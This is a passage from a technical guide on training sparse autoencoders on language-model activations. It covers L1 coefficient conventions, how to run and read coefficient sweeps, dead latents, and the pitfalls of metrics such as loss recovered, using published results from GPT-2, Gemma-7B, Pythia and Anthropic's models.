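| Templeton and colleagues | Average square *n* | Summed | 5 | 5√(1 + *v*²) |
| Gao and colleagues, ReLU baseline | 1 on every token | Summed | λ | About λ√*n* |
| SAELens, main example | Average √*n* | Probably summed | 5 | 5 |
| AI Safety Foundation, default | As supplied, average *m* | Probably averaged | 0.001 | 0.001*n*√*n*/*m* |
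| *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, two baselines | Different at each layer, average *m* | Probably averaged | 0.00107 and 0.00096 | 22.8/*m* and 20.5/*m* |

Anthropic's penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder vector, but this factor requires no extra conversion of the L1 coefficient. Rescaling every decoder vector to length 1, and the encoder to match, leaves the reconstructions unchanged and turns the penalty into an ordinary L1 sum.

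Anyone who can run the code can easily settle the entries marked "probably" by passing the loss function a reconstruction that is wrong by exactly 1 in every component, with all latent activations at zero. The loss is *n* if the code sums the squared error and 1 if it averages it.

Simple conversions between conventions don't explain all the differences in published advice. A guide to SAELens from Nous Research, an AI company, lists 0.00005 to 0.0001 as typical L1 coefficients, at least 50,000 times smaller than the 5 in the library's documentation. Averaging the error over entries instead of summing it would explain a factor of only 768 for GPT-2 small. The guide's numbers may come from an older version of the loss or from activations without normalisation, but that is a guess. With Anthropic's normalisation and a summed loss, a coefficient of 0.0001 would set the threshold at 0.00005 times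 a typical projection and do almost nothing to encourage sparsity.

### Uneven sparsity in GPT-2

Hu trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of every layer of GPT-2 small at once, with the same coefficient for all layers. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) L0 was on the order of 100 in some layers and 10 in others. Average activation length also differed between layers, and the post's explanation is roughly the scaling argument above.

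The higher L1 sums in deeper layers, which the post also presents as a sign of the problem, are weaker evidence than L0, because L1 grows with activation length even when λ is perfectly adjusted. In the two-layer table above, L1 is 3 at the early layer and 12 at the later one after λ is corrected. At a fixed λ, the one-latent formula also implies that shrinkage should be less noticeable for longer activations, contrary to the post's claim, because a latent loses λ/2 whatever its strength.

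In the baseline runs, L0 rose roughly with average activation length across layers, but Hu calls the linear fit unsatisfactory. Activation scale is therefore probably one of several causes of the uneven sparsity.

Hu's proposed fix also changes more than scale. The modified SAE squeezes latent activations into the range from 0 to 1, adds noise to them and lets decoder directions have any length. Its L1 sum no longer grows with the input activations, so the penalty has to grow with the square of their average length, and the new loss includes that factor. The correlation with activation length disappeared, but L0 still rose and then fell with depth. A simpler test would keep the standard SAE and multiply λ by each layer's average activation length.

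### Smaller coefficients for larger activations in Othello-GPT

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 128-entry output of each attention and MLP layer. Activations get larger in later layers, so the team used smaller coefficients there. If the aim was equal sparsity, the coefficients should have been larger instead.

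Larger activations need a larger L1 coefficient because the squared error grows faster with activation scale than the L1 penalty does. If activations become four times as large and the coefficient halves, the penalty falls by a factor of eight relative to the squared error.

The SAEs reconstructed activations almost perfectly, about 75% of their latents were dead, and L0 in the late MLP layers came close to 128. He et al. say that their coefficients may have been too small and link this to the near-perfect reconstruction and the dead latents. But they argue that L0 was high because describing an Othello board takes many features at once, and more as the game goes on. The smaller coefficients in later layers may also have raised L0 there, but this is an inference from the scaling rule and the paper doesn't claim it.

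Dead latents are a surprising result of a weak penalty, since a strong one would be the more obvious cause. Part of the figure may come from the definition. He and colleagues call a latent active if it fires at least once in 50,000 inputs, a far smaller sample than the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues use.

Another explanation fits the numbers, though the paper doesn't discuss it. With almost no penalty, an SAE can reconstruct 128 entries perfectly using 256 latents, one for each entry's positive values and one for its negative values. One latent of each pair fires on every token, so L0 is 128, and the remaining 768 latents, 75% of the dictionary, can die without making reconstruction worse.

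The late MLP dictionaries can't consist entirely of such pairs, because He and colleagues found latents in the last MLP layer that respond to particular legal moves. But with about 256 live latents and an L0 near 128, the average live latent fires on half of all tokens, which is far from sparse. Retraining with coefficients proportional to each layer's activation length would help distinguish the two explanations of the high L0. If Othello positions need many features at once, L0 should still be higher in the late MLP layers than in the early ones.

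## Running a sweep over the coefficient

Converting published coefficients gives researchers a starting point, but they can't tell from it what L0 a new SAE will have. They find out by running a sweep, which means training the same SAE several times with a different λ each time.

### Placing the grid

Only λ should differ between runs. The text, the site in the model (such as one layer's MLP output), the dictionary width, the number of training tokens and the normalisation should stay the same, because each can shift L0 at a given λ. If one of them also varied, the sweep would mix its effect with that of λ.

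The next step is to find one coefficient so high that almost no latents fire and another so low that hundreds do. The firing threshold of λ/2 gives an upper end without any training. An activation's projection onto a latent's direction can't be longer than the activation itself, so a coefficient of twice the activation length stops every latent from firing, if the decoder bias is small. For activations of length √512, that is about 45. One hundredth of this, 0.45, is a reasonable first guess for the lower end, and a short run will show whether L0 is high enough there.

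The values in between should be spaced by a constant ratio, because L0 responds roughly to proportional changes in λ. For seven values from 0.45 to 45, the ratio is 2.15, which gives 0.45, 0.97, 2.1, 4.5, 9.7, 21 and 45. Equal steps would put six of the seven at about 8 or higher. In Anthropic's small models, L0 was already between 9 and 26 at λ = 10, so most of those runs would produce SAEs in which very few features fire.

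### Training and checking each run

Each SAE then trains to convergence. Anthropic suggests 200,000 steps as a default, with 2,048 or 4,096 activations per step and a learning rate of 0.00005 that falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of steps. The falling learning rate flattens every training curve near the end, so L0 may not have settled even if its curve is flat. A better test is to train at one coefficient for twice as long and see whether the final L0 changes.

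Every SAE should be scored on the same held-out tokens, with L0, the L1 sum, normalised MSE, spliced loss and the share of dead latents recorded for each. The L1 sum can be used to check convergence. If two SAEs with different coefficients both fully minimise their loss, the rise in squared error from the lower coefficient to the higher, divided by the fall in the L1 sum, lies between the two coefficients. On Anthropic's one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 lowered the L1 sum by 5.63, so the squared error should have risen by between 11.3 and 28.1. Normalised MSE rose by 0.0356, which is a rise in squared error of about 18, within that range, if the activations have 512 entries, as in Anthropic's 2023 model, and the baseline error is close to 512. When two runs fail the check, at least one of them probably needs more training or got stuck in a poor solution.

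The last step is to add runs where neighboring points on the curve are far apart. In Anthropic's runs on the residual stream of a four-layer model, L0 fell from 33.2 at λ = 5 to 8.7 at λ = 10, with no runs in between. The natural coefficient to try next is the geometric mean of the two, √(5 × 10) ≈ 7.07.

### Reaching a target L0

Some projects need a particular L0, for instance to match an earlier SAE. If two runs bracket the target, the simplest estimate assumes that log L0 falls along a straight line as log λ rises. With L0 values $L_1$ and $L_2$ at coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, the coefficient for a target $L^*$ is

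$$\lambda^* = \lambda_1 \left(\frac{L_1}{L^*}\right)^{1/s}, \qquad s = \frac{\log(L_1/L_2)}{\log(\lambda_2/\lambda_1)}$$

Suppose the target L0 is 50 on the MLP of the four-layer model, where L0 was 69.9 at λ = 5 and 26.5 at λ = 10. The slope *s* is 1.40, and the formula gives λ = 6.35.

Anthropic's results can test the method, because each site has a middle run that can be predicted from the outer two:

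| Site | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 10 | Predicted at λ = 5 | Actual at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6 | 20.1 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264.0 | 26.5 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 33.2 |

The prediction is within 4% for both MLPs but 31% too low for the residual stream, where L0 falls much faster above λ = 5 than below it. Interpolating without logarithms is less accurate at all three sites, with predictions of 70, 175 and 54.

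Bisection assumes only that L0 falls as λ rises. Each run uses the geometric mean of the bracket as its λ, and the half that contains the target becomes the next bracket. For the target of 50, the first run would be at λ = 7.07. If the straight line held, L0 would be 43, which is too low, so the next run would be at 5.95 (L0 of 55) and the third at 6.48 (L0 of 49). Interpolation would have needed only one run instead of three. When the line bends, it makes sense to interpolate first and then interpolate again inside the smaller bracket.

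Both methods can fail. Bisection would move in the wrong direction on the two Gemma-7B runs in which L0 rose with λ. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a different problem in JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a learned cutoff and, in this paper, penalise L0 instead of L1. On toy data with a true L0 of 11, a wide range of coefficients produced an L0 close to 11. A line drawn across such a plateau predicts L0 values that no run near the middle will reach.

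In practice, people accept an L0 close to the target. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* tuned only the coefficient of its adaptive L1 penalty on Llama 3.1 8B and got L0 values of 34.5, 68.8 and 125.8 for targets of 32, 64 and 128. The paper describes plain L1 SAEs as highly sensitive to hyperparameters, so it may be harder to get them close to a target L0.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a sweep by fixing the coefficient at 1.0 and training JumpReLU SAEs towards a target L0 of 80 or 160.

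### Warming up the penalty

In Anthropic's 2024 recipe, λ starts at zero and rises linearly to its full value over the first 5% of training. In a 200,000-step run with a final value of 5, λ reaches 0.5 at step 1,000 and 5 at step 10,000.

The coefficient λ starts low because a new latent has a random direction and reduces the error very little. Training lowers a latent's activation whenever the unreconstructed part of the input has a projection below λ/2 onto the latent's direction.

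Anthropic initializes the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and all biases to zero, so each latent fires on about half of all tokens. For activations of length √*n*, the projection onto a latent's direction is typically around 1. Ignoring what the other latents reconstruct, a penalty of λ = 5 at the first step would push the latent's value down on about 99% of the tokens where it fires. At λ = 0.5, this would happen on only about 20% of them, which leaves time for the latent to turn towards a direction that reduces the error.

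A latent pushed down too far may never recover. *Feature Starvation* explains that the gradient is zero when the input to the latent's ReLU is negative, so a latent with negative input on every token gets no training signal and stays dead. SAELens gives the same reason for warming up L1, and its main example also uses 5% of training. For one kind of JumpReLU SAE, its documentation cites Anthropic's recommendation to extend the warm-up over the whole run.

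If every run in a sweep has the same number of warm-up steps, λ rises five times as fast in a run where its final value is 10 as in one where it is 2. This faster increase may partly explain the dead latents at the high end of the sweep. Repeating the highest run with a longer warm-up would show how much it contributes.

### Learning rate and dead-latent remedies

A high learning rate makes a large early penalty more likely to silence latents. Most SAE training uses Adam, an optimiser that moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step if its gradient keeps the same sign. Over 10,000 warm-up steps, an encoder bias could fall by about 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.00005 and by about 10 at 0.001. If encoder weights have length 1 and typical projections are around 1, a fall of 10 leaves the latent inactive on practically every token. If the learning rate is too low, a short run can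 end with L0 still well above where it would settle.

Several methods revive dead latents. Resampling gives them new weights, ghost gradients supply an artificial training signal, and auxiliary losses train them to reduce the remaining error. These methods have a larger effect at coefficients where more latents die, so they can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. Resampling also causes a temporary jump in L0, so L0 measured soon afterwards will be too high. Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost gradients in its 2024 recipe, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

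The simplest approach is to keep the learning rate and remedies the same throughout. The sweep then shows the effect of λ under that recipe, but a recipe tuned at λ = 5 may do badly at λ = 20. Retuning at every coefficient gives a fairer picture of the best SAE available at each sparsity. Training loss can be used to choose the learning rate at each coefficient, since the runs being compared have the same λ. Trying three learning rates at seven coefficients takes 21 runs. Retuning only at the coefficient someone hopes to use is the worst option, because it makes that point look better than its neighbours.

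### Seeds and pilot runs

L0 seems to vary little between random seeds, but reconstruction can vary more. In three runs of the adaptive SAE from *Feature Starvation* on Pythia-70m, L0 ranged only from 33.7 to 34.1, while explained variance ranged from 0.696 to 0.759. With that much spread, a dip or bump in explained variance at one coefficient could easily be noise. Running three seeds at one or two coefficients gives an estimate of the spread without tripling the compute for the sweep.

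Short pilot runs are useful for finding the smallest and largest λ to include in the sweep, but they are unreliable for choosing the final λ because L0 can keep changing after the other measures have settled. In one comparison, Anthropic trained an SAE for twice as long with half as many latents, and L0 fell by 30% while MSE and the L1 sum changed by less than 1%. Because the number of latents also changed, this doesn't isolate the effect of training length, but it shows that L0 can change a lot while the training loss barely changes.

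A pilot run should at least compress the whole schedule, including the warm-up and the final decay, instead of stopping a long run early. One full-length run can then correct the estimate. Suppose the pilot gives an L0 of 50 at λ = 5, but the full run gives 35. If the slope *s* is 1.4, returning L0 to 50 requires multiplying the coefficient by (35/50)^(1/1.4) = 0.775, which lowers it to about 3.9.

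According to SAELens, a decent SAE usually takes a few hours to train on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Saving the language model's activations to disk avoids running the model again for every coefficient, but the files can be large. For example, 200,000 steps of 4,096 activations, with 512 two-byte entries each, take up about 840 GB. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reduces computation by training a single TopK-type SAE to work at many sparsity levels. On Gemma-2 2B, this SAE matched or beat SAEs trained separately for each level.

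### A sweep on Pythia-160M

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) reports a sweep on a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that here shares one set of 8,192 latents across 32 checkpoints from Pythia-160M's training. Unlike the dictionary in a standard L1 sweep, this one reconstructs weights instead of activations. The weights are the rows of the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for each token.

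The penalty isn't L1 either. For each latent, it averages the tanh of the size of the latent's contribution over all rows and checkpoints. Calling this average *q*, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i q_i\left(1 + \frac{q_i}{0.01}\right)$$

Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a contribution of 10 is only about 1.3 times the penalty for a contribution of 1, whereas under L1 it would be ten times as large. The second factor makes the penalty much larger for latents that fire often. A latent with large contributions in 1% of cases has a penalty of 0.02, while one with large contributions in 10% of cases has a penalty of 1.1, or 55 times as much.

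The team trained seven dictionaries at five weights. As λ rose from 0.4 to 1.8, L0 fell from about 160 to about 23 and explained variance fell from 0.75 to 0.53. The paper also sorts latents by how the length of their decoder vectors changes during the model's training:

| λ | Fits | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 43.2% | 1.2% | 55.0% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 27.8% | 43.4% | 28.3% |
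| 1.2 | 1 | 22.3% | 57.5% | 19.7% |
| 1.35 | 3 | 17.8–18.1% | 66.2–67.3% | 14.4–15.2% |
| 1.8 | 1 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 10.0% |

At a coefficient of 0.4, almost no latents appear to persist through training, while at 1.8 most do, so training at only one value could be misleading. The three fits at 1.35 agree closely, so random variation can't explain the difference. The paper therefore treats the percentages as qualitative. The timing of the main change in the matrix was much more stable, falling between steps 512 and about 1,600 in all seven fits.

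The grid covers L0 unevenly. Interpolating between the two ends of the grid gives an estimated L0 of about 50 at λ = 1.0, which would put about 60% of the total fall in log L0 between the first two weights, with no fit in between. A run near λ = 0.63 would fill this gap. To estimate explained variance at an L0 of 50, the paper interpolates linearly in log L0 between neighbouring fits. Using only the two end fits would give an explained variance of about 0.62.

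Five further fits at λ = 0.3 have L0 values between 203.6 and 203.9 and an explained variance of about 0.78. They omit the sweep's auxiliary loss on dead latents, so they aren't a direct extension of its curve. Extending the sweep's average slope down to λ = 0.3 predicts an L0 of about 230. The lower observed values could come from the missing auxiliary loss or from a bend in the curve. All the explained variances are in-sample because the dictionaries were trained on every row of the matrix.

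### An L1 sweep on GPT-2 with L0 held fixed

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs that could use at most 64 latents per token. They trained the SAEs on GPT-2 with L1 coefficients of 0, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, using five seeds for each. As the coefficient rose from 0 to 0.3, L0 fell from 64.00 to 63.47, and the reconstruction error outside the activations' main direction of variation changed by less than 1%.

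The authors ranked the latents by how much removing each one raised the model's loss, then checked whether each of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained with another seed. The share with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

Their explanation is that about 97% of the variance in these activations lies along a single direction, which TopK can rebuild from many different sets of latents. For most of those sets, the L1 penalty is higher than for a single latent pointing along the direction. That single latent needs an activation of 10 to rebuild a component of length 10. Two latents that each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction, and whose other parts cancel, need activations of 8.3 each, or 16.7 in total. Ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty also had matches for 95–100% of their top 50 latents in all eight models where they were tested.

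## Reading the curve of sparsity against reconstruction

After a sweep, each SAE becomes a point on a plot, usually with L0 on the horizontal axis and normalised MSE or a measure based on spliced loss on the vertical axis. Anthropic's April 2024 results make a convenient example because they are small enough to read in full. They cover three coefficients at each of three sites, and every SAE has 131,072 latents:

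| Site | λ | L0 | L1 sum | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
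| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

### What each step costs

On the one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 removes 61 active latents per token and adds 0.036 to the normalised MSE. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes 19 more and adds another 0.065, so each latent removed in the second step adds six times as much error. At the other two sites, the error added per latent removed rises by factors of 4.6 and 2.7.

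The L1 column helps explain why the first step worsens reconstruction so little. Dividing the L1 sum by L0 gives the average activation of a firing latent, which for the four-layer MLP is 0.36 at λ = 2 and 0.81 at λ = 5. Between these runs L0 falls by 194 but the L1 sum falls by only 38, or about 0.2 per latent. The denser SAE therefore seems to have many latents that fire weakly and add little to the reconstruction. This compares totals from two different dictionaries, so it can't show what happened to any particular latent.

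Loss recovered makes the steps look smaller than they are. On the one-layer model it falls from 98.3% to 96.4% to 91.4%, but the share not recovered rises from 1.7% to 3.6% to 8.6%, more than doubling at each step.

Comparing sites is harder because, even with the same normalisation, a λ of 5 gives an L0 of about 39, 70 and 33 at the three sites, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine the level of sparsity. A higher error at one site also doesn't mean that its SAE is worse, since the activations there may be harder to compress.

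### Checking the exchange rate

The exchange-rate inequality requires the rise in squared error per unit fall in the L1 sum to lie between the two coefficients. To check this for the one-layer model, we assume 512 MLP neurons and a baseline error of 512, since Anthropic's update doesn't give either number. The ratio is then about 3.2 for the step from λ = 2 to λ = 5 and 0.0651 × 512 / 4.47 ≈ 7.5 for the step from 5 to 10, so all three runs are consistent with each other.

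The inequality can also be used in reverse, to estimate the baseline. If $\Delta S$ is the fall in the L1 sum and $\Delta N$ the rise in normalised MSE, the baseline error $B$ has to satisfy

$$\lambda_1 \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta N} \;\le\; B \;\le\; \lambda_2 \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta N}$$

The two steps together put *B* between 344 and 687 for the one-layer MLP, between 1,473 and 2,946 for the four-layer MLP, and between 359 and 719 for the four-layer residual stream. The four-layer ranges fit a model with 2,048 neurons in each MLP and 512 entries in its residual stream, the usual ratio of four to one. With those sizes, the ratios are 3.1 and 7.0 for the MLP and 3.1 and 7.1 for the residual stream.

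The widths are a guess, but the check could have failed even without them. If the two steps at a site had given ranges that didn't overlap, no baseline could have made that site's three runs consistent. But the ranges are wide, so a moderately undertrained run could still pass.

### Comparing two methods

One SAE dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. A method's frontier is the set of its runs that no other run of that method dominates. A sweep can include many runs that aren't on the frontier.

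Rajamanoharan and colleagues list 11 ReLU SAEs for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. Only six are on the frontier of L0 against spliced loss. The densest SAE, with an L0 of 124.8, has a spliced loss of 2.937, worse than the 2.892 of a run with an L0 of 46.4. All six frontier runs have coefficients of 0.00004 or more and at least 88% of their latents alive. The other five have lower coefficients and between 3% and 36% of their latents alive. A line through all 11 points would mostly show the effect of dead latents at the dense end.

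Single points from different methods often can't be ranked. One of the ReLU SAEs at this site has an L0 of 27.8 and a spliced loss of 3.028, while a Gated SAE has an L0 of 8.2 and a spliced loss of 3.200. The Gated SAE is sparser but less accurate, and which is better depends on how much accuracy a reader would give up to have about 20 fewer active latents. The full sweeps show that Gated SAEs are the better method at this site, because every ReLU SAE on the frontier has a Gated SAE that dominates it. For example, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 15.6 and a spliced loss of 2.935 is both sparser and more accurate than the ReLU SAE above.

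When two curves cross, the better method depends on L0. A fair comparison also needs similar training budgets. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute per step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents.

Two methods rarely have runs at the same L0, so comparing them at a fixed L0 requires interpolation. Gao and colleagues draw straight lines between runs after taking logarithms of both axes. The choice of axes matters when there are few runs. For Anthropic's four-layer MLP at an L0 of 150, interpolating on logarithmic axes gives a normalised MSE of 0.088, while linear axes give 0.102. The curve lies below a straight line drawn between runs on linear axes, so linear interpolation overestimates the error, especially for a method whose runs are far apart. Anthropic also warns that L0 can be unstable, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

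A better curve doesn't guarantee better latents. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, showed that gains on proxy metrics don't reliably lead to better practical performance.

### The missing knee

A sharp bend in the curve would be a natural place to stop. If every activation contained exactly 40 features, for example, we might expect the error to fall quickly until L0 reached 40 and hardly at all after that.

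Cunningham and colleagues varied the L1 coefficient and plotted unexplained variance against L0, looking for a "bump" or "knee" in the curve. They consistently found a smooth curve with neither. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into a sparse set of directions, but add that confirming it would take many more experiments.

Results on GPT-4 are smooth too. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised MSE of TopK SAEs, where *k* is the number of active latents. For 131,072 latents, it comes to about

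$$0.50\,k^{-0.235} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

This falls steadily as *k* rises and does not single out any value of *k*. The formula applies only when *k* is far below the number of entries in the activation.

Still, a smooth curve is weak evidence against a single correct decomposition, because the curve can be smooth even when one exists. Suppose every activation contains exactly 40 features with perpendicular directions, and an SAE has found all of them. The features' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Writing *t* for the threshold λ/2, a latent fires if its feature's strength is above *t*, and its activation is then too low by *t*. L0 is therefore 40(1 − *t*), and the share of squared length lost is

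$$\frac{\int_0^t a^2\,da + (1-t)\,t^2}{\int_0^1 a^2\,da} = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

At a threshold of 0.1, L0 is 36 and the share lost is 2.8%. At 0.25, L0 is 30 and the share lost is 15.6%, and at 0.5, L0 is 20 and the share lost is 50%. The curve flattens gradually as L0 approaches 40 and has no knee, because weak features drop out one after another as the threshold rises. In real text the number of features probably also varies from token to token, which would blur any bend further.

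Undertraining could also hide a knee in the curve. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes, while each of Anthropic's runs used about 800 million.

Even on a smooth curve, some points are better than others. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that, in toy models, an SAE whose L0 is too low can improve its reconstruction by mixing correlated features.

### Elbows that come from the axes

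The opposite mistake is to see a knee that depends only on how someone drew the plot. On linear axes, Anthropic's one-layer curve seems to have an elbow at λ = 5, because the segment on the sparse side is six times as steep as the one on the dense side. Taking logarithms changes this ratio. A value of 1 means that the three points lie on a straight line:

| Site | Both axes linear | Only L0 logarithmic | Both axes logarithmic |
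|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

When both axes are logarithmic, the elbow nearly disappears for the two MLPs, and the residual-stream curve bends the other way, with the steeper part on the dense side. If only L0 is logarithmic, the residual-stream curve is almost straight. Three runs per site are too few to tell which description is right.

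On linear axes, the position of an elbow can depend on the range of the plot. Suppose the normalised MSE is exactly 1/L0, a curve with no special point. On a square plot with L0 from 0 to 100 and error from 0 to 0.25, the curve slopes at 45 degrees at an L0 of 20, and most people would put the elbow around there. Extending the horizontal axis to 400 to fit a few denser runs moves that point to an L0 of 40. Anyone choosing λ by eye would then pick a different SAE, even though the original SAEs hadn't changed.

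Logarithmic axes are a better default for spotting a real bend in the curve. For spliced loss, it makes sense to take the logarithm of the increase over the unmodified model's loss, since the loss itself never gets close to zero.

### When MSE and spliced loss disagree

MSE weights errors equally in every direction, so an SAE with lower MSE can harm the model's predictions more. Suppose an activation has a component of length 3 that no later layer uses and one of length 1 that determines the next token. An SAE that drops the longer component has a squared error of 9 but does no harm, while one that drops the shorter has a squared error of 1 and ruins the prediction.

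In real models too, MSE and spliced loss can rank SAEs differently. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's output instead of the activation, while keeping the L1 penalty. At layer 6, one of these end-to-end SAEs had an L0 of 39.7 and raised the model's loss by 0.099. An ordinary SAE with an L0 of 42.8 raised it by 0.228. The end-to-end SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately, so the ordinary one would rank higher by MSE despite raising the loss more.

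MSE and the damage to the model's predictions agree better within a single method. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width. But for the same MSE at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs did less damage than SAEs with other activation functions. The relationship also did not hold in some cases when they changed *k* after training.

*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether the damage comes from shrinkage, which makes reconstructions too short. It gives the original activation the length of the SAE's reconstruction but keeps the original direction. This has almost no effect on the model's output, so the damage must come mainly from errors in direction.

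Spliced loss can also mislead. Braun and colleagues point out that an end-to-end SAE could produce the right output through a different computation in the later layers. Their purely end-to-end SAEs also learned quite different latents from one random seed to another. To make a different computation less likely, they trained a second version that also had to match the original activations in later layers. At layer 6, this version had an L0 of 36.8 and raised the loss by 0.124, still far less than the ordinary SAE did. Reporting both measures takes little extra work, and a large disagreement between them is a reason to look more closely.

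### How 98% recovered can be a large loss

At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss from 2.54 to 30.36. Giving equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would result in a loss of only 12.45. The zeroed model does worse than this because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

One of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' ReLU SAEs at this layer has an L0 of 39.2 and a spliced loss of 3.026. Its loss recovered is

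$$1 - \frac{3.026 - 2.543}{30.359 - 2.543} = 98.3\%$$

The loss has gone up by 0.48, even though that score looks nearly perfect. This raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 12.7 to 20.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so the model's predictions have become much less certain. If random guessing were the zero point, the same SAE would score 95.1%. With the original zero point, an SAE that reduced Gemma-7B to random guessing would still "recover" 64% of the loss at this layer.

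The problem is smaller at sites where ablation does little harm. At layer 20, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss only from 2.543 to 2.688, because the rest of the residual stream passes through unchanged. A ReLU SAE there recovers 79.1% of the loss but raises the loss by only 0.030, about one-sixteenth of the increase from the SAE that recovers 98.3%.

Some scores even exceed 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on the attention output at layer 27, and its L0 rounds to 0.0. Its latents almost never fire, so it outputs little more than its decoder bias, yet it recovers 121% of the loss. The text they used for training and testing differed from Gemma's training data, and at this site, replacing the activation with its average improved the model's predictions on that text.

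The choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs at a single site. Loss recovered is the loss increase rescaled by two constants, so the SAE with the smallest increase always has the highest score. The baseline matters when someone compares scores across sites or models, or treats the percentage as an absolute measure of quality.

### Alternatives to loss recovered

The simplest alternative is the **raw loss increase**, the spliced loss minus the loss of the unmodified model. It needs no ablation and is easy to convert into perplexity. Cunningham and colleagues reported that splicing in their reconstruction at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised perplexity from 25 to 40, a loss increase of 0.47, about the same as in the Gemma example. But the increase depends on the site, and an increase of 0.1 may matter more in a strong model than in a weak one.

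**KL divergence** compares all the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens before and after splicing. If *p* is the original probability of token *v* and *q* is its probability with the SAE in place, the divergence is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Using it avoids scores above 100% and catches changes that cancel out in the average loss. For instance, take two positions in a text where only two next tokens are possible, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the SAE raises the probability of the correct token to 0.8 at one position and lowers it to 0.3125 at the other, the average loss stays the same, but the average KL divergence is 0.15.

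Gao and colleagues suggest a **compute-equivalent** measure, which expresses the damage as the pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss. If each doubling of compute lowered the loss by 0.1, an SAE that raised it by 0.33 would undo 3.3 doublings, leaving a model equivalent to one trained with about a tenth of the original compute. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4 when the baseline is zero ablation, but by their measure, GPT-4 with this SAE spliced in is only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. But the calculation requires knowing how loss depends on compute for similar models of different sizes, which is easier for a family of models with published sizes than for a single model.

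A fourth option summarises the whole sweep instead of each SAE. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, another LessWrong post, uses mean ablation as the baseline and calls the share of loss not recovered the "performance hit". It recommends plotting this against sparsity, which can be written as 1/L0, and fitting a Hill curve, a function borrowed from biology:

$$\text{performance hit} = \frac{(1/L_0)^h}{K^h + (1/L_0)^h}$$

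The curve starts at zero for very dense SAEs and levels off at 1 as L0 approaches zero. *K* is the sparsity at which half of the loss is gone, so a higher *K* is better, and *h* controls how steeply the curve rises. In the post's example, *h* is about 1.01 for ReLU SAEs on the residual stream but 0.46 on the MLP. According to the post, a straight line or an ordinary power law fits some of the data about as well.

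Anthropic's table allows a rough test, though the update doesn't specify which ablation it used. A curve fitted to the runs at λ = 2 and λ = 10 predicts a performance hit at λ = 5 of 4.5% for the one-layer MLP, 6.8% for the four-layer MLP and 7.4% for the residual stream. The actual values are 3.6%, 7.1% and 9.6%. The prediction is close for the four-layer MLP but off by more than a fifth for the other two, so the fitted numbers are better for comparing whole sweeps than for predicting the performance hit of a particular SAE.

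## Dictionary width, training length and comparing L0 across runs

A sweep varies λ and keeps everything else fixed. Published SAEs also differ in dictionary width, training length and evaluation text, and each of these can change L0. An L0 of 40 may therefore mean a different degree of sparsity in one paper than in another.

### More latents at the same λ

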